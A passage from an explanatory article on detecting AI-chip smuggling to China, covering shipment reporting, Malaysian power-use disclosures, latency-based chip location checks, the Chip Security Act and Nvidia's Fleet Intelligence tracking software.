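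To address smuggling, Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or sell a controlled chip, so that if one turned up in China, officials could see who had last reported owning it. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas suggests certifying distributors and having approved logistics firms tell BIS when consignments don't arrive on time. These reports would provide evidence about diversion that no journalist or prosecutor has noticed, and so about the detection rate. However, the burden would fall on thousands of honest shipments, and late deliveries usually have innocent causes.

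Analysts think most diversion took place in the five countries newly subject to licences, but McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries. He would like the government to see every purchase in the world worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Malaysia plans a cheaper check. Data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, its trade minister said, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A site that has imported chips but doesn't run them would use less electricity than its imports imply. On Epoch AI's assumptions about the chip models, the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites would draw about 47 megawatts, so their absence should be easy to spot. Such a shortfall wouldn't prove smuggling, because chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months, as Huang told the Senate committee.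 He added that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all of the boxes, after which Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

### Chip location checks

The most ambitious proposal is to use signals from the chips to verify roughly where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method that Erich Grunewald favours. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip sends back a cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

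Mainland China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be on the mainland. A slow response or no response proves little, because the network may be congested or the chip may be switched off.

Even so, the checks could supply a random sample, which no smuggling model has done. Suppose officials picked 1,000 chips at random from 2 million sold to overseas cloud companies, and 100 failed to prove their location. The 90% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 8.4% to 11.6%, or 170,000 to 230,000 chips. That would be an upper limit on diversion, since some chips would fail for innocent reasons, but the interval would be much narrower than any published smuggling range. The checks would not help narrow the estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million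 H100e already in China, because the owners of those chips have no reason to respond.

Congress is close to requiring something similar. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, cleared its last committee hurdle on 3 December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The bill still has to pass.

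In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could meet them. A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signal-based checks would cost less than the act's alternatives, which include inspections and sworn statements.

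Nvidia has since begun doing a version of this. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas AI cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, software that identifies and locates their chips for US government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, under 2% of the about 7 million from its two main generations that Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025. The providers that agree to install it are also unlikely to be typical of the rest.

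Foreign customers may object more to the controls that could follow the act than to its cost. The act would let the government see where a chip is but not switch it off. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law next year, which would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil who expects that law to pass has a reason to refuse location checks now, or to buy from someone other than Nvidia.
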